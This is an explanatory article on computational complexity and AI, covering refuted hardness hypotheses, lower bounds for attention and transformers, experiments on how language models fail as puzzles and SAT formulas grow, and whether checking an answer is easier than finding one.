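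The refutation also doesn't speed up NP problems in general. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow points out that translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. If the translation turns $n$ cities into $n^2$ variables, even a 3-SAT algorithm that takes $2^{N^{0.9}}$ steps on $N$ variables would need $2^{n^{1.8}}$ steps, far more than the $n^2 2^n$ of dynamic programming.

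### 3SUM, shortest paths and the permanent

Two other well-known hypotheses were refuted in the same month. The 3SUM problem asks whether some three of $n$ given integers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network. The best known methods took about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps respectively, and the hypotheses were that neither exponent could be lowered. An internal Anthropic model lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up the results. For a million integers, $n^{1.9992}$ is only about 1 per cent smaller than $n^2$, even if we ignore constants.

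In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The permanent of a matrix has the same terms as its determinant, but all with plus signs, so for a two-by-two matrix it is $ad + bc$ instead of $ad - bc$. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each expression has more than six billion terms, but a standard shortcut gives the determinant in under a thousand multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. An ordinary computer can also read and rearrange the digits of the numbers, so the theorem does not settle P versus NP, which remains open. The earlier results about exact conditioning also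 still depend on their assumptions.

A long record of failure to find a faster algorithm is now clearly weaker evidence for the remaining hardness assumptions than it seemed. It was the main reason for believing the 3SUM assumption that Bill Gasarch gave in a draft written two years before these events and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). People have also tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, but Gasarch gives more weight to another reason for believing P ≠ NP. Such an algorithm would put every problem in NP into P, whereas only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM. The three refutations also improved running times only slightly, but P = NP would need an exponential improvement.

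### Attention and its faster alternatives

The computation time for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so engineers have proposed many faster substitutes. Some theorists argued, assuming SETH, that every such substitute must lose some of attention's capability.

It uses the orthogonal vectors problem. We are given two lists of $n$ vectors, each with $d$ entries that are 0 or 1, and have to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have no position where both contain a 1. Comparing every pair takes about $n^2 d$ steps. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps when $d = c\log n$.

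To reduce SAT to this problem, we split the variables into two halves. Each assignment to one half gives a vector with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied. In the three-variable formula used earlier, setting $p_1$ true leaves only the second clause unsatisfied, which gives $(0,1,0)$. Setting $p_2$ true and $p_3$ false leaves only the third unsatisfied, which gives $(0,0,1)$. These vectors are orthogonal, so the two assignments together satisfy the formula. With $m$ variables, each list has $2^{m/2}$ vectors, so an algorithm that took about $(2^{m/2})^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps would solve SAT in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)m}$ steps.

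We can also reduce orthogonal vectors to attention. Let each vector $a$ of the first list be a query and each vector $b$ of the second a key, and set the score of a pair to $-2\ln n$ times the number of 1s they share. Softmax weights each key in proportion to the exponential of its score, so an orthogonal pair gets weight 1 and any other pair at most $1/n^2$. Give every key the value 1, and add one extra key with score 0 and value 0. If the total weight of the real keys for a query is $W$, the attention output is

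$$\frac{W}{1+W}.$$

This is at least $1/2$ if some key is orthogonal to the query and at most $1/n$ otherwise. With 1,000 vectors in each list, we only have to distinguish 0.5 from 0.001. An algorithm that approximates attention in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for all inputs would therefore refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) proves a more precise result for the case where each query and key has about $\log n$ entries. If all the entries are much smaller than $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can approximate attention accurately in nearly linear time. If they may be of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, SETH implies that no algorithm can do so in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Large entries matter because they let a query put most of its weight on a few tokens.

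Alman and Yu (2024) extended the argument from attention to whole architectures in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*. They proved that a transformer can find the most similar pair among many documents, and that under a standard conjecture of this kind no algorithm can do so in truly subquadratic time. If the conjecture holds, no architecture that fast can solve the task in general. This includes Mamba, whose running time is nearly linear. The bound is on total time, so a fast architecture might still succeed by writing a long enough chain of thought.

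These results can still rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, though no longer on SETH. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the new SAT algorithms are not known to give a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors, because the known reduction is from SAT to orthogonal vectors and not the reverse. The best known algorithm for orthogonal vectors takes $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$ steps, which gets closer to $n^2$ as $c$ grows. Alman and Song's proof assumes that finding approximate nearest neighbours is hard, and Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed in 2019 that this is equivalent to the hardness of orthogonal vectors, so the attention bound still follows from the conjecture.

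The conjecture itself now has less support. Fischer's result refutes another hypothesis that had supported a version for longer vectors. That version still follows from a hypothesis about SAT with clauses of unlimited length, which Brunner and colleagues list as open. The new algorithms work only for a fixed clause length. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives hardness for vectors slightly longer than $(\log n)^2$ from a new assumption about a special family of formulas. The reductions are still valid but have lost their source of hardness, as *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) says of a similar group of results.

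Refuting the orthogonal vectors conjecture would not automatically give a fast algorithm for attention. The conjecture concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out a fast approximation that works well on ordinary text.

### Bounds that need no assumption

Some limits on transformers come from counting how much information can pass from one part of the text to another. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) used this method in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. Suppose a prompt first lists the town where each of $n$ companies is based, then the company each of $n$ people works for, and finally asks in which town Ann works. The transformer has one layer with $H$ attention heads, and each head produces a vector of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each.

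In a single layer, the final position's query depends only on the final token. From the list of towns, each head can pass on only a weighted sum of vectors and the total weight, which makes $d+1$ numbers. The heads together therefore pass on at most $H(d+1)p$ bits. These bits are the same whichever company Ann works for, because that information is in a different part of the prompt. If the network always answered correctly, we could keep the bits fixed, change Ann's company and read off every company's town. The bits must therefore contain the whole list, which takes about $n\log_2 n$ bits when there are $n$ possible towns:

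$$H(d+1)p \geq n\log_2 n.$$

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048. The layer must therefore fail on some prompts once there are more than about 5,300 companies. This holds even if P = NP, because the argument depends on the number of bits rather than the number of steps.

A second layer avoids the problem, since the first can find Ann's company and the second can look up its town. A chain of thought that writes down the company also avoids it. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a similar bound for deeper networks. For any fixed number $L$ of layers, the width a network needs to look up $L$ facts in sequence grows as a power of the length of the text.

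Chukhin's paper gives an unconditional lower bound for orthogonal vectors. Circuits of any fixed depth with only "and", "or" and "not" gates need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ of them to solve the problem when the vectors' length is a large enough power of $\log n$. An architecture whose forward pass amounts to a smaller circuit of this type can't solve the problem, even if the conjecture is false. But the theorem doesn't cover circuits with majority gates, which are needed to simulate log-precision transformers.

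### What AI-found proofs show about ceilings

In March 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that decides whether a logical formula has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. He asked how fast the number of steps must grow with $n$ for the best possible machine, taking the hardest formula for each $n$. Gödel wrote that if it grew only like $n$ or $n^2$, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, because we could choose $n$ so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

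This problem is NP-complete. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that the new SAT algorithms also speed up guess-and-check computations in general. If checking a proof takes time proportional to its length, a machine can search all proofs of length $n$ in $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. This is faster than exponential time, but still far slower than what Gödel had in mind.

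An AI system that proves one famous theorem hasn't broken any bound on proof search, because Gödel's question is about how search time grows with proof length over all formulas. If P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time search misses some theorems with short proofs, but these may not be theorems that anyone wants to prove.

The discovery counts against using such bounds to forecast what machines can do. In 2025, someone could have correctly noted that proof search is NP-complete and that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially, and wrongly concluded that AI systems could not settle problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm in 14 million tokens, enough to write only 1,400 texts of 10,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{50{,}000}$ texts of that length, so the model's proposals must have been enormously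 better than random ones. We can't infer from class bounds how good a trained model's proposals can be on the problems people care about.

This also weakens Nathan Myhrvold's prediction that people who work on computationally hard problems will always have work to do. Impagliazzo told AFP, in the interview The Standard published, that AI may now do most of the solving while people verify and explain, a role they may keep only until the following year.

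The 14 million tokens cover only one success and exclude the large amount of computation used in training. To estimate how often such systems succeed, we would also need to know how many open problems they have tried and failed to solve. A handful of solved problems can refute a claim that machines can't do such work, but we can't use them to predict which problem will be solved next.

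## How models fare as puzzles grow

The best-known experiment on how language models handle growing puzzles comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Sikka and Sikka cited to support their argument. The researchers chose four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time, and used a simulator to check every move. They compared models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with counterparts that answer more directly. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and tried every puzzle size 25 times.

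On small puzzles the direct models matched or beat the reasoning models with fewer tokens, but on medium ones the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but as they neared that size they began to write less, even though most had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far such reasoning scales.

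A model can fail on a larger puzzle because there are more possibilities to search, because there are more steps to carry out without a mistake, or because the answer no longer fits within the output limit. Only the need to search has much to do with the difference between P and NP. The four puzzles involve these difficulties to different degrees.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
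| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks | $2^n-1$ | Long execution and long output |
| Checker Jumping, $n$ pieces per colour | $(n+1)^2-1$ | Execution, plus some search for anyone who doesn't know the pattern |
| River Crossing, $n$ pairs of people | Depends on the boat | Search for a safe sequence of trips |
| Blocks World, $n$ blocks | Depends on the arrangement | Search for a shortest plan |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575, but a simple rule gives every move, so there is almost nothing to search. If we number the moves in binary and the disks from the smallest up, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, is the number of the disk to move. Move 6 is 110 in binary, with its last 1 in the second place, so disk 2 moves.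 The full list of moves is too long for any algorithm to print in time polynomial in the number of disks, so a model's failure at twenty disks is no evidence about NP-hard problems.

### What the replies explain

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate that each Hanoi move takes about eight tokens. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or about 65,500 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. They conclude that the models ran out of tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) adds that models often cut their answers short, writing that the pattern continued but that they would not list the rest. A program that only checks the list of moves marks such an answer wrong, even if the model has learned the method.

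The output limit can't explain the whole collapse. When Shojaee and colleagues checked the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed during its reasoning, hardly any were correct for puzzles with eight or more disks. An eight-disk solution takes only 255 moves, or about 2,000 tokens. The models may have written less on harder puzzles because they learned in training to stop early, but that doesn't show what a longer chain of thought could have computed.

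Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible, a flaw that Khan and colleagues credit Lawsen with pointing out. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but six or more pairs can't cross with that boat, so scores on those sizes are meaningless. Khan and colleagues found, however, that OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, also failed with five pairs, which is possible, and sometimes answered that the puzzle was logically impossible.

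With a Python interpreter, o4-mini and the older GPT-4o both solved the versions with up to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searches all positions. That search covers at most $2^{11}=2{,}048$ positions for five pairs and a boat, but up to $2^{41}$, about two trillion, for twenty pairs, which makes it impractical. With twenty pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o ran a faulty plan without detecting the fault. O4-mini found a fault in its first plan by simulating it, then found a method that works for any number of pairs. Khan and colleagues describe too few sessions to estimate a success rate, but the sessions do show that banning tools can make a model fail a puzzle it could otherwise solve.

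These replies do not affect one of Apple's findings, that giving the models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly changed the puzzle size at which they failed. Since the algorithm removes any need to search, the models must have failed to carry it out.

### Mistakes without any search

If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $m$ moves with probability $p^m$. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model that is 99.99 per cent accurate per move would finish thirteen disks only 44 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, the success rate would be 53 per cent for six disks, 28 for seven, 8 for eight and 0.6 for nine, a collapse at about the same number of disks as the one seen in Claude's reasoning.

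Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this kind of explanation with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, all of which have fast algorithms. The tasks included reversing lists, adding and multiplying long numbers, and writing the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave the binary rule and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still failed as $c$ grew. Even the full list of 1,023 moves would take only about 8,000 tokens, so this experiment measures execution.

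The assumption of independent mistakes did not fit their data well. They suggest instead that small errors in attention build up over the whole text and cause a wrong token once their combined size crosses a threshold. If the errors can point in two independent directions, the predicted accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise in a particular model with a particular prompt. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. It stays high for a while and then drops, whereas independent mistakes would cause losses from the start. The general formula has a second adjustable number for the count of directions, and it fitted nearly all the results. The exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because that model switched methods as the numbers grew. When the prompt prescribed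 a method, the formula fitted.

The size at which a model fails also depends on the prompt. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit's place was labelled. With this prompt, Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary one. *LEAD* (2026) examines another remedy, in which the model sees only the current position, makes one move and starts afresh, so that earlier text can't interfere.

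Some tasks show no collapse over the sizes tested. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests models on the equivalence class problem, in which a model must work out which items belong together from statements that link them in pairs. At $n=144$, GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 were wrong about 1 per cent of the time, while Gemini-3-Flash without extended reasoning was wrong up to 22 per cent of the time. This task also has a fast algorithm, so the difference comes from how reliably the models follow long chains.

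### Newer models on easy and hard problems

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) tests the difference between P and NP-complete problems more directly. It compares twelve models on twelve families of problems, each with a polynomial-time version and an NP-complete version, and reports the percentages solved at the first attempt.

| | Polynomial-time | NP-complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 68.4 |
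| Average of three proprietary models | 91.7 | 62.9 |
| Average of nine open models | 54.5 | 26.2 |

Every model did worse on the NP-complete versions than on the polynomial-time ones, by 9 to 54 points, as we would expect if the NP-complete problems require more search. But the choice of model predicted success better than the class of problem did. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more of the NP-complete problems than the average open model solved of the polynomial-time ones. Colouring the edges of a graph was difficult in both versions for all but the three strongest models. The comparison doesn't show how accuracy changes with puzzle size, so we can't infer a growth rate from it.

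Tools can do much of the execution for a model, but the model still has to search. *Codoku* (2026) tests coding agents on 300 puzzles about programs, in three sizes. The agents used their tools heavily to look for candidate solutions but often failed to produce a valid answer. In its successful runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made a median of 49 tool calls on small puzzles and 78.5 on large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol checked its work more often as the puzzles grew. Because these counts leave out the failed runs, they probably understate how much the effort grew.

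Without tools, strong models still lose accuracy quickly on some tasks. In *MechReasoner* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered questions about how physical systems change, a task that seems to need careful tracking more than search. Its accuracy fell by 19.6 to 75 percentage points between the simplest and the most complex questions, depending on the type of question. Many of the failed answers were mostly right, but the test gives no credit unless every part is correct, which makes any decline look steeper.

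### Random 3-SAT

With 3-SAT, experimenters can adjust the difficulty without changing the number of variables. They draw clauses at random and vary the clause ratio $\alpha$, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. An assignment satisfies each random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments for $n$ variables is

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n}.$$

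A random 3-SAT formula with 75 variables has, on average, more than 20 million satisfying assignments at a ratio of 3.5 clauses per variable and about 0.05 at a ratio of 5.5, so at most about one formula in twenty is satisfiable at the higher ratio.

Random 3-SAT formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable near 4.26 clauses per variable, and the change becomes more abrupt as formulas grow. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that large random formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost certainly unsatisfiable. In October 2026 it was still open whether the threshold settles at a constant for 3-SAT as formulas grow. OpenAI has since resolved the conjecture that it does, and *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) gives a version of the argument for human readers. Ordinary SAT solvers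 take longest near the threshold, because formulas below it have many solutions and contradictions turn up early in formulas well above it.

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave language models 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, so their accuracy was close to perfect at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero at 5 and above. A program that always printed "satisfiable" would show the same apparent collapse at the threshold. Only GPT-5's answers changed steadily with the ratio, though the change came too late and too gradually.

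To rule out such habits, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of formulas that differ by one small edit, such as a flipped literal, with one satisfiable and the other not. A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly, so always giving the same answer scores zero and guessing at random scores 25 per cent on average. GPT-5 scored 79 per cent with 25 variables and 35 per cent with 50, but at 50 variables only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit.

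This experiment mainly measures search, since a model can't show that a formula is unsatisfiable by guessing one assignment. Exponential growth could plausibly exhaust a budget between 25 and 50 variables. The bound of $1.307^n$ steps, the record for 3-SAT before October 2026, gives about 800 steps for 25 variables and 650,000 for 50, ignoring the other factors in the running time. But random formulas can be easier than the worst case, and nobody knows which method GPT-5 used.

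For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on 2-SAT, which has two literals per clause and can be solved by a fast algorithm. GPT-5 still did well at up to 50 variables, which supports the view that search caused its trouble with 3-SAT. Length may have contributed too, because 2-SAT reaches its threshold at one clause per variable, so formulas of comparable difficulty are much shorter. Claude Opus 4's performance collapsed even on 2-SAT, so its low 3-SAT scores alone are not good evidence that NP-completeness caused its failure.

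### A claim to reach NP

In *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests underestimate models because the prompts are poor. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 on four tasks, with 100 problems per task, all at the hardest level. One task was Vertex Cover, which means choosing a limited number of points in a graph so that every line touches a chosen point. Another was planning a trip through several cities. Some prompts contained only solved examples, some added a worked example without backtracking, and others showed a depth-first search that backs out of dead ends. These are Claude's success rates in per cent.

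| Task and mode | Solved examples | Step-by-step example | Search example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, no thinking | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertex Cover, thinking | 2 | 21 | 31 |
| Trip Planning, no thinking | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Trip Planning, thinking | 4 | 26 | 40 |

The prompt and the longer reasoning each achieved little alone but worked far better together. Best-of-3 sampling and rounds of self-correction never scored above 9 per cent on these two tasks. Qwen3 reached 30 per cent on trips but only 2 per cent on Vertex Cover. The experiment measures search, and it shows that a score near zero may reflect the prompt. It tests only one level of difficulty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain as problems grow.

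Xia and colleagues also claim that search prompts let a model solve all problems in NP, rather than only those in P, with polynomially many tokens. But their theorem counts only the tokens "along any single accepting computational path". This leaves out every failed guess, as does the running time of the imaginary nondeterministic machine used to define NP. A real model has to write out its failed guesses, and if they are counted, the problems it can solve with polynomially many tokens are still only those in P.

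The two halves of the proof also use different meanings of "path". In the half showing that the model can solve every problem in NP, the steps it takes to explore and backtrack aren't counted. The other half, showing that it can solve nothing more, relies on checking that each token on the path is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. That check works only if the path is the entire transcript, including every dead end. If "path" meant the entire transcript in both halves, the theorem would imply P = NP.

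Xia and colleagues also state a theorem that chains of exponential length can solve everything in EXPTIME. The theorem is correct, but they assume that thinking mode allows chains that long. They call exponential scaling entirely feasible for practical instances, which is true when the inputs are small enough. They report results at only one difficulty level, so those results can't show where it stops being feasible.

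### Nine puzzles at rising levels

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including SAT, Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and Rubik's Cube. Each puzzle had at least five levels of difficulty, and a program checked every answer. The token budget did not increase with the level. Average accuracy across all the puzzles fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4.

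The results for individual puzzles don't follow their complexity classes. GPT-5 Pro solved SAT, which is NP-complete, at every level up to the sixth, but failed at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, which needs almost no search. Sudoku on an $n^2 \times n^2$ grid is also NP-complete, yet nearly every model failed at it from level 1 on, and GPT-5 Pro got no further than level 1. The researchers chose the levels separately for each puzzle, so the levels may not be comparable between puzzles, and the steep drop between levels 3 and 4 may partly reflect how far apart they set those levels.

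Utsho and colleagues also recorded a "collapse" when a model gave no complete, readable answer within its budget. Collapses made up almost half of the results for Kimi K2 Thinking but hardly any for GPT-5 Pro. Because this category combines long outputs, faulty formatting and endless searches, we can't tell from it which of them stopped the model.

They argue that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to shallow pattern matching. But their own formula implies that a model that followed the right algorithm with rare slips would also fail abruptly. They estimate the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks as $p^{2^n-1}$, where $p$ is the chance of getting one step right, so each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success.

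### Reading growth rates from accuracy curves

Two different procedures can produce almost the same success rates as puzzles grow. Suppose one model follows a polynomial-time algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps, and its errors build up according to Raju and Netrapalli's formula with $r = 1/60^4$. Another makes no errors but must find the only solution among $2^{n/10}$ candidates with 64 random guesses. Their success rates in per cent are as follows.

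| Size $n$ | Polynomial algorithm with errors | Exponential search on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99 | 98 |
| 50 | 87 | 87 |
| 60 | 63 | 64 |
| 70 | 42 | 39 |
| 80 | 27 | 22 |
| 100 | 12 | 6 |

With 25 attempts at each size, as in Apple's experiment, chance alone typically shifts a score near 25 per cent by about nine points in either direction, so nobody could use such a graph to tell these two models apart. The curves separate clearly only at larger sizes, where both are close to zero and measuring the difference would take hundreds of attempts.

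Experimenters can learn more by varying something besides puzzle size. Doubling the searching model's budget moves its curve ten variables to the right, because ten more variables double the number of candidates. Doubling the other model's budget doesn't help, because it already has all the steps it needs. Making its steps more reliable does help, and halving $r$ lets it handle puzzles about 19 per cent larger at the same accuracy. Supplying the algorithm, as Apple did, or adding an easy counterpart such as 2-SAT also helps to distinguish the need to search from errors in execution.

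The number of tokens a model needs for the puzzles it solves is more informative than its accuracy, provided the token budget doesn't cut off the difficult cases. If this number doubles with every ten extra variables from 50 to 200, we can reasonably expect the model to struggle at 250. This forecast applies only to that model, prompt and way of generating puzzles. It can't establish that the growth is exponential, because some polynomial passes through any finite set of points. A different prompt or a short program may also replace the model's method with a faster one.

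## Whether checking an answer is easier than finding one

In the puzzle experiments, a short program could check every solution, even for puzzles that no model could solve. Researchers often generalise from such cases to a principle: checking an answer is easier than finding one. Some plans for supervising AI systems more capable than people depend on it. But the principle can mean at least four things:

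- Some problems are easier to check than to solve.
- All problems are easier to check than to solve.
- Checking is easy in absolute terms.
- This particular checker can check this particular answer more easily than find one as good.

Anyone who relies on a checker needs the last of these claims to be true, and needs enough resources to do the checking. The usual argument that checking is easier than finding cites P ≠ NP, which would establish this only for some problems.

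### What P ≠ NP would establish

Let $R(x,y)$ mean that $y$ is a correct answer to the question $x$. Finding an answer means producing some $y$ with $R(x,y)$, given only $x$, and checking one means deciding whether $R(x,y)$ holds, given both. For SAT, $x$ is a formula and $y$ is an assignment that satisfies it. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula, although checking whether a given assignment satisfies a formula takes only polynomial time. The same is true of every other NP-complete problem.

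For some problems in NP, checking an answer takes about as much work as finding one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. P ≠ NP doesn't imply that checking is easier for problems outside NP, because NP by definition contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this point in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people believe checking is generally easier because they generalize from problems they have already selected for being easy to check.

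Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one for problems in P, and this would still be true if P = NP. To test whether $C$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, we can choose a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 tests, each with a new random vector, miss an error at most once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 tests take at most 60 million multiplications, while multiplying the matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

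### Knowing that an answer exists

P ≠ NP concerns yes/no problems, but people usually want a solution. For SAT this makes little difference, because we could use a fast yes/no method as the perfect evaluator described earlier and find a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. The same search works for every problem in NP, since "does $x$ have a certificate that begins with these bits?" is also a question in NP and therefore reduces to SAT. Finding a certificate of $m$ bits takes about $m$ such questions.

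The yes-or-no questions used to find an answer may be harder than the original question, though. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that deciding whether a number is prime is in P. A factor is a certificate that a number is not prime, but their algorithm can establish that 8051 has factors without finding any. We could find one by asking whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and 45, and then repeatedly halving the range. This leads to 83 after about seven questions, but nobody knows a fast way to answer such questions for large numbers.

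### Hard problems whose answers someone knows

In the factoring problem described earlier, finding the factors is far harder than checking them. John D. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that checking two 1,000-digit prime factors takes only a split second. Whoever multiplied the primes has made a hard problem to which they already know the answer.

P ≠ NP would not guarantee that anyone can make such puzzles. It would mean that every fast method fails on some formulas, but those formulas might be so rare that nobody could produce them, let alone produce them with their solutions. The puzzle-maker needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Formally, $f$ is one-way if a polynomial-time program computes it and, for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm $A$ and every polynomial $p$,

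$$\Pr_r\big[f(A(f(r))) = f(r)\big] < \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

for random strings $r$ of $n$ bits, once $n$ is large enough.

Generating hard problems together with their solutions requires a one-way function. Suppose a fast program turns random bits $r$ into a hard problem and its solution, and let $f(r)$ be the problem alone. Anyone who could invert $f$ could find bits that produce the same problem, run the program on them and read off a solution. So if the problems are hard to solve, $f$ is hard to invert. Conversely, every one-way function supplies such problems. The maker picks $r$, publishes $f(r)$ and asks for an input that produces it.

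If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists knew then and know now.

| World | Some NP inputs are hard | Random inputs can be hard | Hard inputs with known answers | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No | No | No | No |
| Heuristica | Yes | No | No | No |
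| Pessiland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minicrypt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Internet security relies on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania. In Heuristica, P ≠ NP, but a fast program could solve nearly every NP problem anyone could generate. So even if P ≠ NP, finding answers to the NP problems people meet could still be feasible.

### Claims without a short proof

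A satisfying assignment is a short certificate that a formula is satisfiable, but there is no obvious short certificate that a formula is unsatisfiable. The difference in size can be enormous in practice. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to study ways of colouring the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$ all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 and fits in less than a kilobyte, but the solver's proof that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. A shorter proof may exist, but unless NP = coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of any kind.

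"This tour is the shortest" is the same type of claim, because a shorter tour would refute it but nothing so simple would confirm it. Sikka and Sikka's tour example is therefore not evidence that ordinary answers are hard to check. Checking "This tour is under 1,000 kilometres", for example, only requires adding up distances. Even a claim that a tour is the shortest can sometimes have a usable proof. For the 85,900-city problem mentioned earlier, researchers published data that let a program confirm that no shorter tour exists.

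No algorithm can check some other claims. Suppose a program $H$ could determine whether any program halts on any input. We could then write a program $D$ that reads a program's text, uses $H$ to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite. $D$ would then halt on its own text if and only if it didn't halt on it, so $H$ can't exist. If a program does halt, we can confirm this by running it to the end, but we can't calculate in advance how long to wait.

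### The maker's choice

Wentworth uses the halting problem to argue that producing an answer can be easier than checking one. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Producing is easier here because the programmer can choose a simple case, while the checker must handle any program it is given.

This example does not conflict with P ≠ NP. In the notation above, the question $x$ is always the same ("write a program that halts"), so the maker can memorise one answer and reuse it. The relation $R$ is undecidable, so the task lies outside NP. For a yes/no problem, checking can't be harder than solving if we may choose what counts as a proof, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly.

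Several replies to the post point out that it compares making an answer with checking one that comes without a proof. A maker who had to supply a proof could easily do so for a program that prints one word. Similarly, it is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but there is no known fast way to recognise such a number from the product alone. If the maker also supplies the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime.

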